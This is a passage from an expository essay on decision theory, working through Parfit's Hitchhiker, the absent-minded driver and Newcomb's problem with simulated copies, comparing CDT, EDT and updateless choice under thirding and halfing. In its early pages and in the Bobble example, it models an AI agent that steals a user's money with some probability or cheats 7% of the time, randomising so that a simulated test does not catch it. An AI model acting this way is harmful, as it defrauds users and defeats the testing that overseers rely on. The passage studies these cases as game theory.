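The earliest published statement of the correspondence seems to be AlephNeil's LessWrong post *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010). The post starts from the driver's problem and rewrites it as a single choice followed by the move of a predictor who uses the same probabilities as the driver. Swapping the order of the two moves then gives what the post calls "a probabilistic variant" of Parfit's Hitchhiker. The swap makes no difference to someone choosing a policy, because both moves follow the same *p*. It does matter to an agent who is sure which move is his, because he continues if he moves first, since exiting earns nothing, and takes *a* instead of *b*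 if he moves second.

An appendix to *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) gives a numerical example. An AI agent manages a user's money and gets a payoff of 1 if it invests the money or 3 if it steals it. The user first runs the agent once in simulation and withholds the money if it steals there, which leaves the agent with 0. This is the hitchhiker's tree with a = 3 and b = 1. The agent does best by stealing with probability 1/4, for an expected payoff of 9/8.

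### The general solution

For other values of a and b, the best plan takes only a few lines to derive. Let p be the probability of paying, and assume that a is greater than b and b is greater than 0. The copy refuses with probability 1 − p, which leads to 0. The copy pays and the hitchhiker refuses with probability p(1 − p), and both pay with probability p². So

U(p) = ap(1 − p) + bp² = ap − (a − b)p².

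The slope of this is a − 2(a − b)p. It starts at a, falls steadily as p rises, and reaches zero at

p = a / (2(a − b)).

This is below 1 only if a is greater than 2b, and the policy then earns a²/(4(a − b)). If a is 2b or less, U rises until p = 1, so the best plan is to always pay.

The hitchhiker should sometimes refuse only if the fare is more than half of what his life is worth to him. Suppose a hitchhiker who always pays starts refusing with some tiny probability. He is equally likely to refuse in the run and in town. Refusing in town saves him the fare, a − b, and refusing in the run loses him a rescue worth b, so the change is an improvement only if the fare is greater than b.

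With the usual amounts, a is 1,000,000 and b is 999,000. The formula for p gives 500, far above 1, so the hitchhiker should always pay. Randomising, which gets so much attention in the literature on the absent-minded driver, is therefore irrelevant to the usual version of the hitchhiker problem. The driver's payoffs, by contrast, correspond to a fare of three quarters of the value of the rescue.

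The same threshold appears if we treat the copy and the hitchhiker as two players with shared interests, as *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* also does with the AI agent. A secret random draw decides which player is simulated. If the players could agree that one always invests and the other always steals, they would steal successfully half the time and earn 3/2 on average, more than 9/8. The example therefore has to require both to behave alike, as Gilboa's two-agent version of the driver's problem did. In general, splitting the roles earns a/2, which beats always paying only if a is greater than 2b, so the hitchhiker loses nothing by this requirement at the usual fare.

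### What the theories recommend

As in the original story, a follower of CDT or EDT who is certain that he is really in town refuses to pay. A simulated copy with the same certainty also refuses, so he is left in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, a follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether the box is full. They count this against EDT, because a rational agent should not expect information to make it worse off. The simulated run has the same effect as the blindfold, because a hitchhiker who knows about it can't treat the sight of the town as proof that he has been rescued.

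Very little doubt is enough to make a follower of CDT pay. Let s be his credence that he is the copy, and suppose he expects to pay on the other occasion. If he is the copy, paying gains a rescue worth b. If he isn't, paying costs him the fare. So he should pay if sb is greater than (1 − s)(a − b), which simplifies to

s > (a − b)/a.

With the usual amounts, he should pay if he thinks the chance that he is the copy, s, is more than one in a thousand. The forum post *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* similarly argues that even a small probability of being in the simulation would be decisive, because the million is so much larger than the thousand. If he expects to pay, both choices occur every time, so thirding and halfing agree that s is 1/2. Paying is then worth 499,000 more than refusing.

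If he expects to pay with some other probability c, thirding gives him a credence of 1/(1 + c) that he is the copy. The advantage of paying over refusing becomes

(a − 2(a − b)c) / (1 + c).

The numerator is the slope of U at c, so for any a and b, the best plan is the only ratifiable policy for a follower of CDT who accepts thirding. The hitchhiker's policy affects U both in the run and in town. The slope of U is therefore the sum of the effect of changing the policy in the run while holding it fixed in town and the effect of changing it in town while holding it fixed in the run. The best plan is ratifiable because a causal reasoner with thirding beliefs adds up the same two effects. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states the general result for any number of decision points and information sets. In larger problems, however, a ratifiable policy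 can still be worse than the best plan.

A follower of EDT who accepts thirding treats his choice as evidence about the other occasion too, and so maximises

2p(a − (a − b)p) / (1 + p).

The same formula gave the driver 0.53. Its slope is zero at p = √(1 + a/(a − b)) − 1, which is 1 or more exactly when b is at least 2a/3. So he always pays if the fare is at most a third of the value of his life, although always paying is the best plan for fares up to half that value.

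Suppose that a = 5 and b = 3. Always paying is the best plan and earns 3. Someone who follows EDT with thirding pays with probability about 0.87 and averages 2.84, because about 13% of the time the copy refuses and he dies. But when he seems to be in town, he values his policy at 3.03. The driver's problem has the same mismatch between the average per trip and the average per decision point, and halfing removes it in both cases.

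| Case | a | b | Best plan (average payoff) | EDT with thirding (average payoff) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker, usual amounts | 1,000,000 | 999,000 | 1 (999,000) | 1 (999,000) |
| Hitchhiker, high fare | 5 | 3 | 1 (3) | 0.87 (2.84) |
| AI agent managing money | 3 | 1 | 0.75 (1.13) | 0.58 (1.07) |
| Absent-minded driver | 4 | 1 | 0.67 (1.33) | 0.53 (1.28) |

A follower of a policy-based theory maximises U(p) directly and gets the best plan in every row.

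### Updateless choice as a game for one player

The construction works for many other problems with predictors. Each problem becomes a tree with payoffs at the ends, chance nodes for random events and decision nodes for the agent. Wherever a predictor's move depends on what the agent would do in some situation, a decision node replaces that move and joins the information set for the situation. The last step is to find the behavioural strategy with the highest expected payoff from the start of the tree. AlephNeil presents updateless decision theory as essentially this step. It requires no self-locating beliefs, so the disagreement between thirders and halfers doesn't affect it.

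Counterfactual mugging, another problem in AlephNeil's post, illustrates the method. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100. On tails it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent who has seen heads gains nothing by paying. Once a decision node replaces the prediction, the agent must decide whether to push a button without knowing how the coin landed. Pushing costs $100 on heads and earns $10,000 on tails, an average gain of $4,950. The agent should therefore push, which means paying in the original problem.

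Game theorists have studied such trees, and their results apply here. The expected payoff is always a polynomial in the probabilities that the agent chooses. Its degree is at most the largest number of decisions on any one path, which is why the highest power in the hitchhiker's U is p². In a 2023 paper, Tewolde and colleagues also show how to build a tree for any given polynomial. Finding the best plan is therefore as hard as maximising polynomials in general, a problem for which no efficient method is known. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues ran experiments on 61 larger problems, some of them about testing agents in simulation. They found that a commercial solver that guarantees the best plan could handle only tiny cases, so they concentrated on finding policies that a follower of CDT with thirding would see no reason to change.

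### What the game leaves out

Whoever draws the tree has to decide which parts of the world count as the agent's own choices. The smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, resembles Newcomb's problem with an unreliable predictor. AlephNeil gives the lesion a chance node and the predictor a decision node, on the grounds that the lesion has already interfered with the agent's decision procedure, while the predictor only responds to it. This distinction is reasonable, but it comes from outside the game, and one commenter on the post said that it "seems like cheating". In the same discussion, Wei Dai explained that he had intended a more ambitious approach, in which the agent would know its own source code and work out for itself what depends on its decisions. He acknowledged problems with this that he did not know how to solve.

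The tree also cannot represent uncertainty about calculations. In the problem decision theorists call Agent Simulates Predictor, the predictor is a simple program, and the agent is powerful enough to work out the prediction before choosing. What the agent should conclude from the prediction depends on how it reasons about its own reasoning, but the tree represents all such reasoning as already complete. A similar difficulty arises if we replace the coin in counterfactual mugging with a distant digit of π, which the agent could in principle calculate.

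Finally, a one-player game treats the rescuer as a mechanism, but she may have aims of her own and may need resources to make a forecast. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) analyse such a case in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*. Alice can entrust her savings to an AI system from a company called Bobble. If the system cooperates, each side gains $25,000. If it cheats, Alice loses $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. Alice can first pay $7,000 to simulate the system and learn what it will do.

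In one equilibrium, Alice expects Bobble to cheat and walks away without simulating. In another, she simulates with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts blindly, while Bobble cheats 7% of the time. At that rate, her expected loss from blind trust is 7% of $100,000, which equals the price of a simulation. If Bobble cheated less often, she would stop simulating. So how often a hitchhiker should pay such a rescuer depends on her costs as well as his payoffs. Alice's simulation also shows what the system will actually do, whereas the rescuer's run is a separate draw. This difference matters when the agent can toss a coin.

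### What should a hitchhiker who never pays make of being in town?

If the rescuer never errs, a hitchhiker who would always refuse to pay never reaches town. The rescuer's forecast, however, is about what he would do there. It is hard to say what this means, because supposing that he is in town contradicts the rest of the story, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, including both that he pays and that he refuses.

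Giving the rescuer a tiny error rate would remove the contradiction. If, one time in 10,000, she gave the hitchhiker a lift whatever she predicted, one who never pays would sometimes reach town, and what he did there would be an ordinary fact. But he might reasonably act differently towards a perfect predictor than towards a nearly perfect one, so this changes the question slightly.

A better solution is to ask how the hitchhiker responds to an input. A decision procedure can receive the sights and sounds of a town even if there is no town, and it will still respond. A policy in updateless decision theory is a rule that maps inputs to actions, so it can include a response to an input that the agent would never receive from the real world. The rescuer then needs to know only which action the hitchhiker's rule gives for the input "you are in town".

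When she makes her forecast by running a copy of the hitchhiker, this literally happens. If the hitchhiker's policy is never to pay, the copy seems to itself to be in town, but the real hitchhiker never gets there. A copy that knows this policy should therefore conclude that it is the copy, just as a driver who always exits knows that he is at the first intersection. Thirding and halfing agree on this. But if it is the copy, paying would get the real hitchhiker rescued, so a follower of CDT would want to pay, and never paying is not ratifiable.

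The transparent version of Newcomb's problem is more complicated if the agent also has a choice when the box is empty. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* considers a "rebel", who takes both boxes if he sees the million and only the empty box if he doesn't. If the predictor fills the box only for agents who will actually take one box, neither a full nor an empty box is consistent with what the rebel does. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this by having the predictor consider only what the agent would do if he saw a full box. The complication doesn't arise for the hitchhiker, because he has no choice to make if the rescuer leaves him in the desert.

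## How does Newcomb's problem become a problem about where you are?

The predictor in Newcomb's problem can make its forecast as the hitchhiker's rescuer did, by running a copy of the agent. It shows the copy two boxes, sees whether the copy takes one or both, and puts the million in the real opaque box only if the copy takes one. An agent who knows this can't tell whether the boxes in front of it are the real ones. If they are, the opaque box is already full or empty, and taking both boxes gains an extra 1,000. If they are simulated, the predictor hasn't yet filled the real box, and taking one box causes the predictor to put the million there. So even a follower of CDT, who thinks nobody can influence the past, may have a reason to take one box.

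### Where the argument comes from

In 1979 the philosopher David Lewis, a defender of CDT, wrote that the ideal way to predict whether he would take his thousand would be to put a replica of him in a replica of his predicament and see what it did. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, finds it strange that Lewis and others described such a predictor without asking how they would know that they were not the replica. Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, wrote a paper on this question in about 1986, but the journal *Mind* rejected it.

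The earliest published version seems to be *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, a November 2005 blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He imagines someone who counts the letters in a few words from a childhood memory and takes one box because the total is odd. A predictor that is never wrong would have to foresee even this. He therefore calls the prediction "you-complete", meaning that anyone who could make it could predict everything else about the person. He concludes that the predictor must be running a simulation so detailed that it is another copy of the person.

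One reader objected that the predictor needs to forecast only one choice, which might depend on a small part of the brain. Aaronson answered that people could base the choice on any memory or feeling. His answer is a good reason to think that a predictor nobody can outwit would need a very detailed model. But most people don't choose that way, and a cruder predictor might do well with them. Suppose for now that the predictor runs a copy of the agent, and that the agent knows it.

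Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, used the argument to answer one of Nozick's points in favour of two-boxing. Nozick imagined a friend who can see into the opaque box from behind. Whatever the friend sees, he will want the agent to take both boxes, so the agent should do so even without hearing from him. Neal replies that if the agent is in a simulation, the friend may be absent or may be simulated too. A friend who understood the set-up wouldn't know whether he was looking into the real box, and Neal thinks he would recommend taking only the opaque one.

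The forum post *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* later extended this argument from Newcomb's problem to a broad class of problems in which the agent has no memory of earlier choices. In these problems, as in the hitchhiker's, the best plan is always acceptable to an agent who follows CDT with thirding beliefs.

### What each choice is worth

Cooper and colleagues give the calculation in its simplest form. The agent has credence 1/2 that it is the copy, in which case taking one box is worth 1,000,000 more than taking both. It has credence 1/2 that it is real, in which case taking one box is worth 1,000 less. One-boxing is therefore better by

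0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500.

One-boxing comes out ahead by the same amount whatever the agent assumes its counterpart will do. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, by a mathematics student who reached the argument independently, assumes that the counterpart is equally likely to take one box or both. One-boxing is then worth 750,250 and two-boxing 250,750, so the difference is again 499,500.

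The credence of 1/2 is also better supported here than in the driver's problem. In the game tree, the copy chooses first. Each of its two choices leads to a point where the real agent chooses, and all three points belong to one information set. Every run of the problem passes through exactly two of them, one for the copy and one for the real agent. This resembles Sleeping Beauty with a coin that always lands tails, so thirders and halfers agree that the agent should have credence 1/2 that it is the copy, whatever its policy.

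### Payoffs that add and payoffs that interact

Let q be the probability of taking only the opaque box, and suppose that the copy and the real agent each make their own random draw. If the copy takes both boxes and the real agent takes one, the payoff is 0. The other three cases give an expected payoff of

1,000,000q² + 1,001,000q(1 − q) + 1,000(1 − q)² = 1,000 + 999,000q.

The terms in q² cancel, so the graph is a straight line. The best plan is q = 1, and randomising gains nothing. The driver's expected payoff, 4p − 3p², has a squared term, which is why his best plan lies between p = 0 and p = 1.

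The table shows where the squared term comes from. "Yes" stands for continuing, paying or taking one box. In the driver's and hitchhiker's problems, a "no" at the first point fixes the payoff, whatever the agent would have done at the second.

| First point, second point | Driver | Hitchhiker, usual amounts | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 1 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Yes, no | 4 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
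| No, yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No, no | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Coefficient of the squared term | −3 | −1,000 | 0 |

The last row is the sum of the payoffs for "yes, yes" and "no, no" minus the sum of the other two. It measures how much the value of one choice depends on the other. Continuing at the second intersection lowers the driver's payoff by 3 if he continued at the first, and makes no difference if he didn't. In Newcomb's problem the payoffs simply add, because the copy's choice is worth a million whether the real agent takes one box or both, and the real agent's choice is worth a thousand whether the opaque box is full or empty.

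Because the effects of the two choices add, a follower of CDT's best choice doesn't depend on what they expect to do on the other occasion, as the driver's did. One-boxing is better by 499,500 either way, so taking one box for certain is the only ratifiable policy. A follower of EDT also prefers one-boxing, but values it at 999,000 more than two-boxing if the copy is perfect, because they also count what the choice indicates about the other occasion. Neal points out that the two figures are consistent, since each run of the problem includes two choices and a gain of 499,500 from each makes 999,000 in total.

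Interacting payoffs can keep the driver on a bad policy, which is more harmful than making a policy unstable. The forum post *cdt edt udt* changes his payoffs to 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for the end of the road. He should continue both times. But if he expects always to exit, he believes he is at the first intersection and would take the second exit if he continued, so he exits immediately to get 1 instead of 0. In Newcomb's problem, no such expectation can make two-boxing look better.

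The payoffs add only because the predictor relies on a single run. If it ran three copies and went by the majority, as in another of Neal's cases, one copy's choice would affect the prediction only when the other two disagreed, so the value of each choice would again depend on the others.

### When the agent can see into the box

If both boxes are transparent, the predictor has to decide what to show the copy. Suppose that it always shows the copy a full box, and fills the real one only if the copy leaves the thousand behind. An agent who sees an empty box then knows that it is real and takes both. If q is now the probability of taking one box on seeing a full one, the expected payoff is

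1,000 + 1,000,000q − 1,000q².

Apart from the 1,000 that the agent can always take, this is the hitchhiker's formula with the usual amounts. The squared term returns because the real agent sees a full box only if the copy took one box, just as the hitchhiker reaches town only if his copy paid. The term is too small to make randomising worthwhile. The agent's policy now affects its credence that it is the copy, as it does for the hitchhiker.

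The best plan changes if the predictor shows the copy an empty box instead, and fills the real one only if the copy takes just that box. The rebel, who takes both boxes only if he sees the million, then earns 1,001,000. His copy takes only the empty box, so the predictor fills the real one, and the real agent takes both. An agent who sees a full box knows he is real, so taking both is right under all the theories. The right answer to the transparent version therefore depends on what the predictor shows the copy.

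A cautious predictor might run two copies of the agent, one facing a full box and one facing an empty box, and put the million in the real box only if both take one box. Before looking, an agent who always takes one box should think it 2/3 likely that it is a copy. If it then sees a full box, it can rule out being the copy with the empty box, and its credence that it is a copy falls to 1/2. If it sees an empty box, it must be a copy. In general, if n copies see a full box, such an agent who sees a full box should have credence n/(n + 1) that it is a copy.

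The order of the runs matters if the predictor is looking for a forecast that will come true. It might show a copy one state of the box, stop if the copy's choice matches that state, and otherwise try the other state. An agent who takes one box when it is full and both when it is empty will match whichever state the predictor tries first, so it gets a million if the predictor starts with a full box and a thousand if it starts with an empty one. An agent who always takes one box gets the million either way, but the predictor needs one run if it starts with a full box and two if it starts with an empty one. If a coin toss decides the order, thirders put this second agent's chance of being a copy at 3/5 before it looks, and halfers put it at 7/12. Both put it at 1/2 once the agent sees a full box.

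The predictor could also try to show the copy whatever the real agent will see. But what the real agent sees depends on what the copy does, so the predictor would need a second copy to decide how to fill the first copy's box, a third to fill the second's, and so on without end. Kovařík (2024) deals with a similar regress by giving each simulation a small chance of failing. Before playing a game, the players watch a simulation of their own situation, in which simulated players watch a further simulation, and so on until one fails. This is strategically equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly, so the standard results about cooperation in repeated games carry over.

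### Why would a copy care about the money?

The argument assumes that the copy wants the real agent to be rich. The copy gets nothing, and the predictor will probably switch it off once it has chosen. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* acknowledges that the argument may fail here. Neal accepts that an agent who would not care about the real agent's winnings if it were the copy should decide as though it were real, because if it is the copy, its choice affects nothing it cares about. A follower of CDT with these preferences takes both boxes, as does its copy, so the real agent gets 1,000.

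Some thought experiments include this assumption explicitly. *Can you control the past* discusses a case with an AI system and its perfect copy, where the system is stipulated to want money only for itself and not to care about copies.

Neal doubts that such indifference is coherent. He argues that people change from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me" in so narrow a sense would have no reason to care about their own future. This does not seem to follow, because people's future selves grow out of their present selves and remember them, while the real agent has neither connection to the copy. An agent could therefore care about its own future and not about a separate being with the same past. Neal's position is also in some tension with his own conditions for Newcomb's problem, under which participants care only about the money they obtain themselves.

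A better reply is that the copy needs very little concern for the real agent. If the copy values each of the real agent's dollars at w times what the real agent does, one-boxing is better when 0.5 × 1,000,000w > 0.5 × 1,000, or w > 1/1,000. Another, which Neal suggested in 2006, is to suppose that the agent always meant to give the money to charity, so that the copy and the real agent want the same thing. This is a fair test of CDT. The usual argument for two-boxing doesn't depend on selfishness, since a charity would also rather have an extra 1,000. So the objection limits the argument to agents with some concern for their counterparts or for a shared cause, and a purely selfish follower of CDT still takes both boxes.

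### Could the agent find out which one it is?

The agent might pinch itself to prove that it is real. Aaronson replies that the copy would do and say exactly the same. For the copy to match the agent, the predictor must simulate the surroundings too. In Neal's example, a pencil lead breaks during a calculation and changes the person's decision. The predictor therefore needs a sealed room whose contents it knows in detail, and it must finish the simulation before the real agent starts to deliberate.

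Under current physics, nobody can perfectly copy a human being, because an unknown quantum state cannot be duplicated. Neal thinks a simulation could in principle be close enough to be conscious, but that some people's copies would still have a significant chance of choosing differently from them. It would be much easier to copy a program on an ordinary digital computer, along with the program's surroundings. Neal also relies on functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. Someone who is sure that no simulation could be conscious will conclude that they are not a simulation, and Neal agrees that the argument then fails.

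If an agent could reliably tell whether it was the real agent or the predictor's copy, the forecast would be wrong. The copy would take one box, and the real agent would take both, for a total of 1,001,000. A predictor that is reliable with such agents must therefore hide any clue that they would act on.

Weak clues about whether the agent is real or the copy don't help it much either. As with the hitchhiker, a chance of about one in a thousand of being the copy is enough to favour taking one box, so an agent who is 99.8% sure of being real should still do so.

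The argument can fail if the agent learns who it is from a clue that doesn't break the link between the two choices. Cooper and colleagues mention twins in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The twins reason alike but wear different coloured shoes, so each can look down and see which twin she is, while her choice remains good evidence about her sister's. A twin who follows CDT and is certain of her identity betrays her sister. Likewise, an agent who knew of some trivial difference between itself and the copy could be sure it was real, and would take both boxes even if the copy reliably chose as it did.

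### Is it still the problem Nozick posed?

In 1969, Nozick set aside the easy case of someone who believes in backward causation, and so thinks that their choice causes the money to be there. For that person "there is no problem", he wrote in a passage that the LessWrong post *can anyone explain to me why cdt two boxes* quotes. They take only the opaque box. A critic could say that the simulation argument replaces the hard problem with this easy one.

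The simulation argument doesn't involve backward causation, because each event affects only later ones. The predictor scans the agent, the copy chooses, the predictor fills the box or leaves it empty, and then the real agent chooses. In the discussion under *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, one reader still felt that CDT could not allow a choice to be linked to an earlier prediction. Neal replied that two people are making two decisions, which CDT can treat separately. The only unusual feature is that neither person knows which of the two they are. He compared this to someone who knows from family lore that they descend from a famous person, but not whether they are the grandchild or the great-grandchild.

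In the standard problem, the agent knows that the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, but an agent who may be the copy doesn't know this. If the predictor told the agent that it was real, the predictor would have to tell the copy the same thing, since otherwise it would be testing the copy in a different situation. An agent who understood this would learn nothing from being told, so telling it wouldn't restore the standard problem.

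Neal accepts that this may break the rules of Newcomb's problem, but argues that the problem doesn't count against CDT either way. If the rules exclude simulation, he thinks an almost perfect predictor is impossible, so the intuition that one should take one box with such a predictor is no evidence against CDT. If the rules allow simulation, CDT also recommends taking one box. This defence works only if near-perfect prediction requires simulating the agent, and it covers only near-perfect prediction. With the usual amounts, EDT recommends one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. A predictor could reach that accuracy using ordinary statistics about which kinds of people take one box, and Neal would take both boxes against such a predictor.

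## What changes when the predictor is sometimes wrong?

If a predictor always runs an exact copy and acts on its choice, it is never wrong about an agent who chooses the same way every time. Most writers on Newcomb's problem assume a less accurate predictor. Neal cites several who set the accuracy at 90% or 95%, and reports that Newcomb himself didn't insist on a perfect predictor. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, but Neal thinks many people would still take only one. If the agent might be a copy, the right choice depends on what causes the predictor's errors as well as how common they are.

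### A predictor that only sometimes simulates

Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that is right 75% of the time. It tosses a fair coin. On tails it runs a copy of the agent and fills the opaque box only if the copy takes one box. On heads it fills the box with probability 1/2 without running a copy. It is always right when it runs a copy and right half the time when it guesses, which gives 75% overall. Taking one box is then worth 750,000 on average, and taking both is worth 251,000.

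Other accuracies work the same way. Let r be the predictor's accuracy and s the probability that it runs a copy instead of guessing. It is right with probability s + (1 − s)/2, so s = 2r − 1. A predictor with 90% accuracy, for example, runs a copy 80% of the time and guesses the other 20%.

This has the structure of Sleeping Beauty. The agent chooses once if the predictor guesses and twice if it simulates the agent, and can't tell these choices apart. In the 75% case, a halfer gives simulation a probability of 1/2 and splits this equally between the copy and the real agent, so the credence in being the copy is 1/4. A thirder counts three equally common decision points, one of which is the copy's, so the credence is 1/3. If the probability of simulation is s, the halfer's credence is s/2 and the thirder's is s/(1 + s). Both equal 1/2 when s = 1, so the dispute made no difference with a perfect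 predictor.

### How accurate does the predictor have to be?

Let M be the prize that may be in the opaque box, K the amount in the clear box, and q the probability of taking one box. The opaque box is full with probability sq + (1 − s)/2, and the agent collects K with probability 1 − q. The expected payoff is therefore

U(q) = M(1 − s)/2 + K + (sM − K)q.

This is a straight line in q, so the best plan is to take one box if s > K/M, which means r > (1 + K/M)/2, and both boxes if r is lower. With the usual amounts, the threshold for r is 0.5005.

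*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for an imperfect predictor, with 10 and 1 in the boxes. The threshold accuracy is then 0.55, where every policy earns 5.5 on average. The paper's program, which evaluates whole policies, switched from taking two boxes to taking one at this accuracy.

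The case for one-boxing depends on how much more likely the box is to be full for a one-boxer than for a two-boxer, so the predictor need not be equally accurate about both. Suppose it is right about 95% of one-boxers but only 10% of two-boxers. It then fills the box for 95% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers. The difference, 0.05, replaces s, and with the usual amounts it is still fifty times the minimum needed to favour one-boxing.

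A follower of CDT still weighs a gain of M as the copy against a loss of K as the real agent. With thirding, the advantage of one-boxing is

(sM − K)/(1 + s).

This is positive exactly when s > K/M, so a thirder who follows CDT takes one box whenever the best plan does. With halfing, the advantage is

sM/2 − (1 − s/2)K,

which is positive only if s > 2K/(M + K). With the usual amounts, this raises the required accuracy from 0.5005 to about 0.5010, a difference nobody would notice in practice.

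The difference between the thirder's and halfer's credences matters more if the prize is smaller. Suppose M = 2,000, K = 1,000 and r = 0.8, so the predictor simulates 60% of the time. One-boxing earns 0.8 × 2,000 = 1,600 on average, and two-boxing earns 0.2 × 2,000 + 1,000 = 1,400. The thirder's credence in being the copy is 0.6/1.6 = 0.375, so one-boxing looks better by 0.375 × 2,000 − 0.625 × 1,000 = 125. The halfer's credence is 0.3, so one-boxing looks worse by 0.7 × 1,000 − 0.3 × 2,000 = 100. The halfer therefore takes both boxes and earns 200 less on average than the thirder.

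| M = 2,000, K = 1,000 | Advantage of one-boxing at r = 0.8 | Takes one box if r is above |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan | 200 | 0.75 |
| CDT with thirding | 125 | 0.75 |
| CDT with halfing | −100 | 0.83 |
| EDT with thirding | 500 | 0.67 |
| EDT with halfing | 200 | 0.75 |

### Why halfing and thirding come apart

Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, proved a general result that covers this case. It applies to additive games, in which the agent's choices don't affect how often it chooses or what it knows, and the effect of each choice on the payoff doesn't depend on the other choices. In these games, an agent that follows CDT with thirding always gets the highest average payoff, while one that follows CDT with halfing sometimes doesn't. Newcomb's problem with occasional simulation is additive because the predictor's coin determines how many choices there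 are, and the effects of those choices on the payoff add up.

Conitzer gives an example of a halfer going wrong in the ordinary Sleeping Beauty set-up. At each waking, Beauty presses Left, which pays 3 if the coin landed heads, or Right, which pays 2 if it landed tails. Always pressing Left earns 1.5 on average and always pressing Right earns 2, since she collects twice after tails. But a halfer expects 1.5 from pressing Left now and only 1 from pressing Right, so she presses Left. She has split the probability of tails between two wakings, although each pays in full. The halfer in Newcomb's problem makes the same mistake by giving the copy's choice a weight of only s/2, although that choice is worth M whenever the predictor simulates, which has probability s.

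EDT corrects this in Newcomb's problem for a halfer, who then counts the effects of both choices. A thirder who follows EDT, however, counts simulated runs twice, as with the driver's longer trips. Suppose the accuracy in the small-prize case falls to 0.7. One-boxing now earns 1,400 on average and two-boxing 1,600. A thirder has a credence of 0.8/1.4, or about 0.57, that the predictor ran a simulation. Under EDT, the thirder therefore values one-boxing at 1,571 and two-boxing at 1,429, and one-boxes despite the lower average earnings.

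EDT with halfing also fails in some additive games. Conitzer imagines a three-sided coin that lands heads, tails or on its edge with equal probability. Beauty wakes once in a red room after heads, once in a blue room after tails, and once in each after edge. Left pays 3 after heads or tails, and Right pays 2 at each waking after edge. Always pressing Left earns 2 on average, and always pressing Right earns 4/3. In the red room, a halfer thinks heads and edge equally likely, so she expects 1.5 from pressing Left. If she presses Right, she has strong evidence that she also does so in the blue room, so she expects half of 4, which is 2. She therefore presses Right, which earns less on average than always pressing Left.

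These results favour combining thirding with CDT, but Conitzer doesn't think they settle what Beauty should believe. A halfer could say that once Beauty is awake, she should do what looks best by her present beliefs, even if she would have planned something else.

Neal argues for thirding without relying on payoffs. He holds that people should take everything they remember into account by conditioning on the fact that someone with exactly those memories exists. If Beauty's wakings differ in small random details, two wakings make any particular set of memories about twice as likely to occur as one does, which gives the thirder's answer. But an exact copy has the same memories as the real agent, so running it doesn't make those memories any more likely to occur. Neal's principle therefore leaves the probability of simulation at s, as halfing does.

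### An unreliable rescuer

The same model fits Parfit's Hitchhiker. With probability s the rescuer runs a copy of the hitchhiker and follows its choice, and otherwise she tosses a fair coin. As before, a is the value of a free ride and b the value of being rescued and paying. A hitchhiker who pays with probability p gets a lift with probability (1 − r) + (2r − 1)p. Once in town he expects a − (a − b)p, so

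U(p) = [(1 − r) + (2r − 1)p][a − (a − b)p].

With the driver's payoffs, a = 4 and b = 1, and an accuracy of r = 0.9, U(p) = 0.4 + 2.9p − 2.4p². This is highest at p ≈ 0.60, where it is about 1.28. Always paying earns only 0.9, and never paying earns 0.4. For these payoffs, the slope of U at p = 0 is 11r − 7, so if r is below 7/11, or about 0.64, the hitchhiker does best never to pay and to hope the predictor wrongly expects payment.

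| Rescuer's accuracy (a = 4, b = 1) | Best probability of paying | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 1.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.29 | 1.30 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.60 |

With these payoffs, the hitchhiker is worst off with a rescuer who is right 80% of the time (r = 0.8). A more accurate rescuer is more likely to pick up people who usually pay and less likely to pick up people who usually refuse. The hitchhiker therefore gains from extra accuracy only if he pays more than half the time, and his best policy is to do that only when r is above 0.8.

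With the usual amounts, the hitchhiker should always pay if the rescuer's accuracy, r, is above about 0.50025. This threshold is half as far above chance as the one in Newcomb's problem. Taking one box always costs a thousand, but a hitchhiker who pays loses the fare only if he gets a lift, and a rescuer who is almost guessing leaves him behind about half the time.

Thirding still leads a follower of CDT to the best plan, no matter how accurate the rescuer is. As with a perfect rescuer, the slope of U combines the gain from paying as the copy with the cost of paying in town, each weighted by how often that choice arises.

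Halfing gives a slightly different answer. When r = 0.9, a = 4 and b = 1, a halfer who follows CDT settles on paying with probability 0.66 instead of 0.60, and earns 1.27. This assumes he rules out cases where a guess leaves him in the desert, since he has no choice to make there, and uses the coin's known bias for what happens next.

A hitchhiker who never pays can also reach town if the rescuer is unreliable. At r = 0.9, the rescuer runs a copy of him 80% of the time and gives him a lift on a guess 10% of the time. If he seems to be in town, his credence that he is the copy should be 8/9, and thirding and halfing agree. Paying then looks better by (8/9) × 4 − (1/9) × 3, or about 3.2. At r = 0.6, his credence that he is the copy is only 1/3, and refusing looks better by 2/3.

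### The same accuracy from different errors

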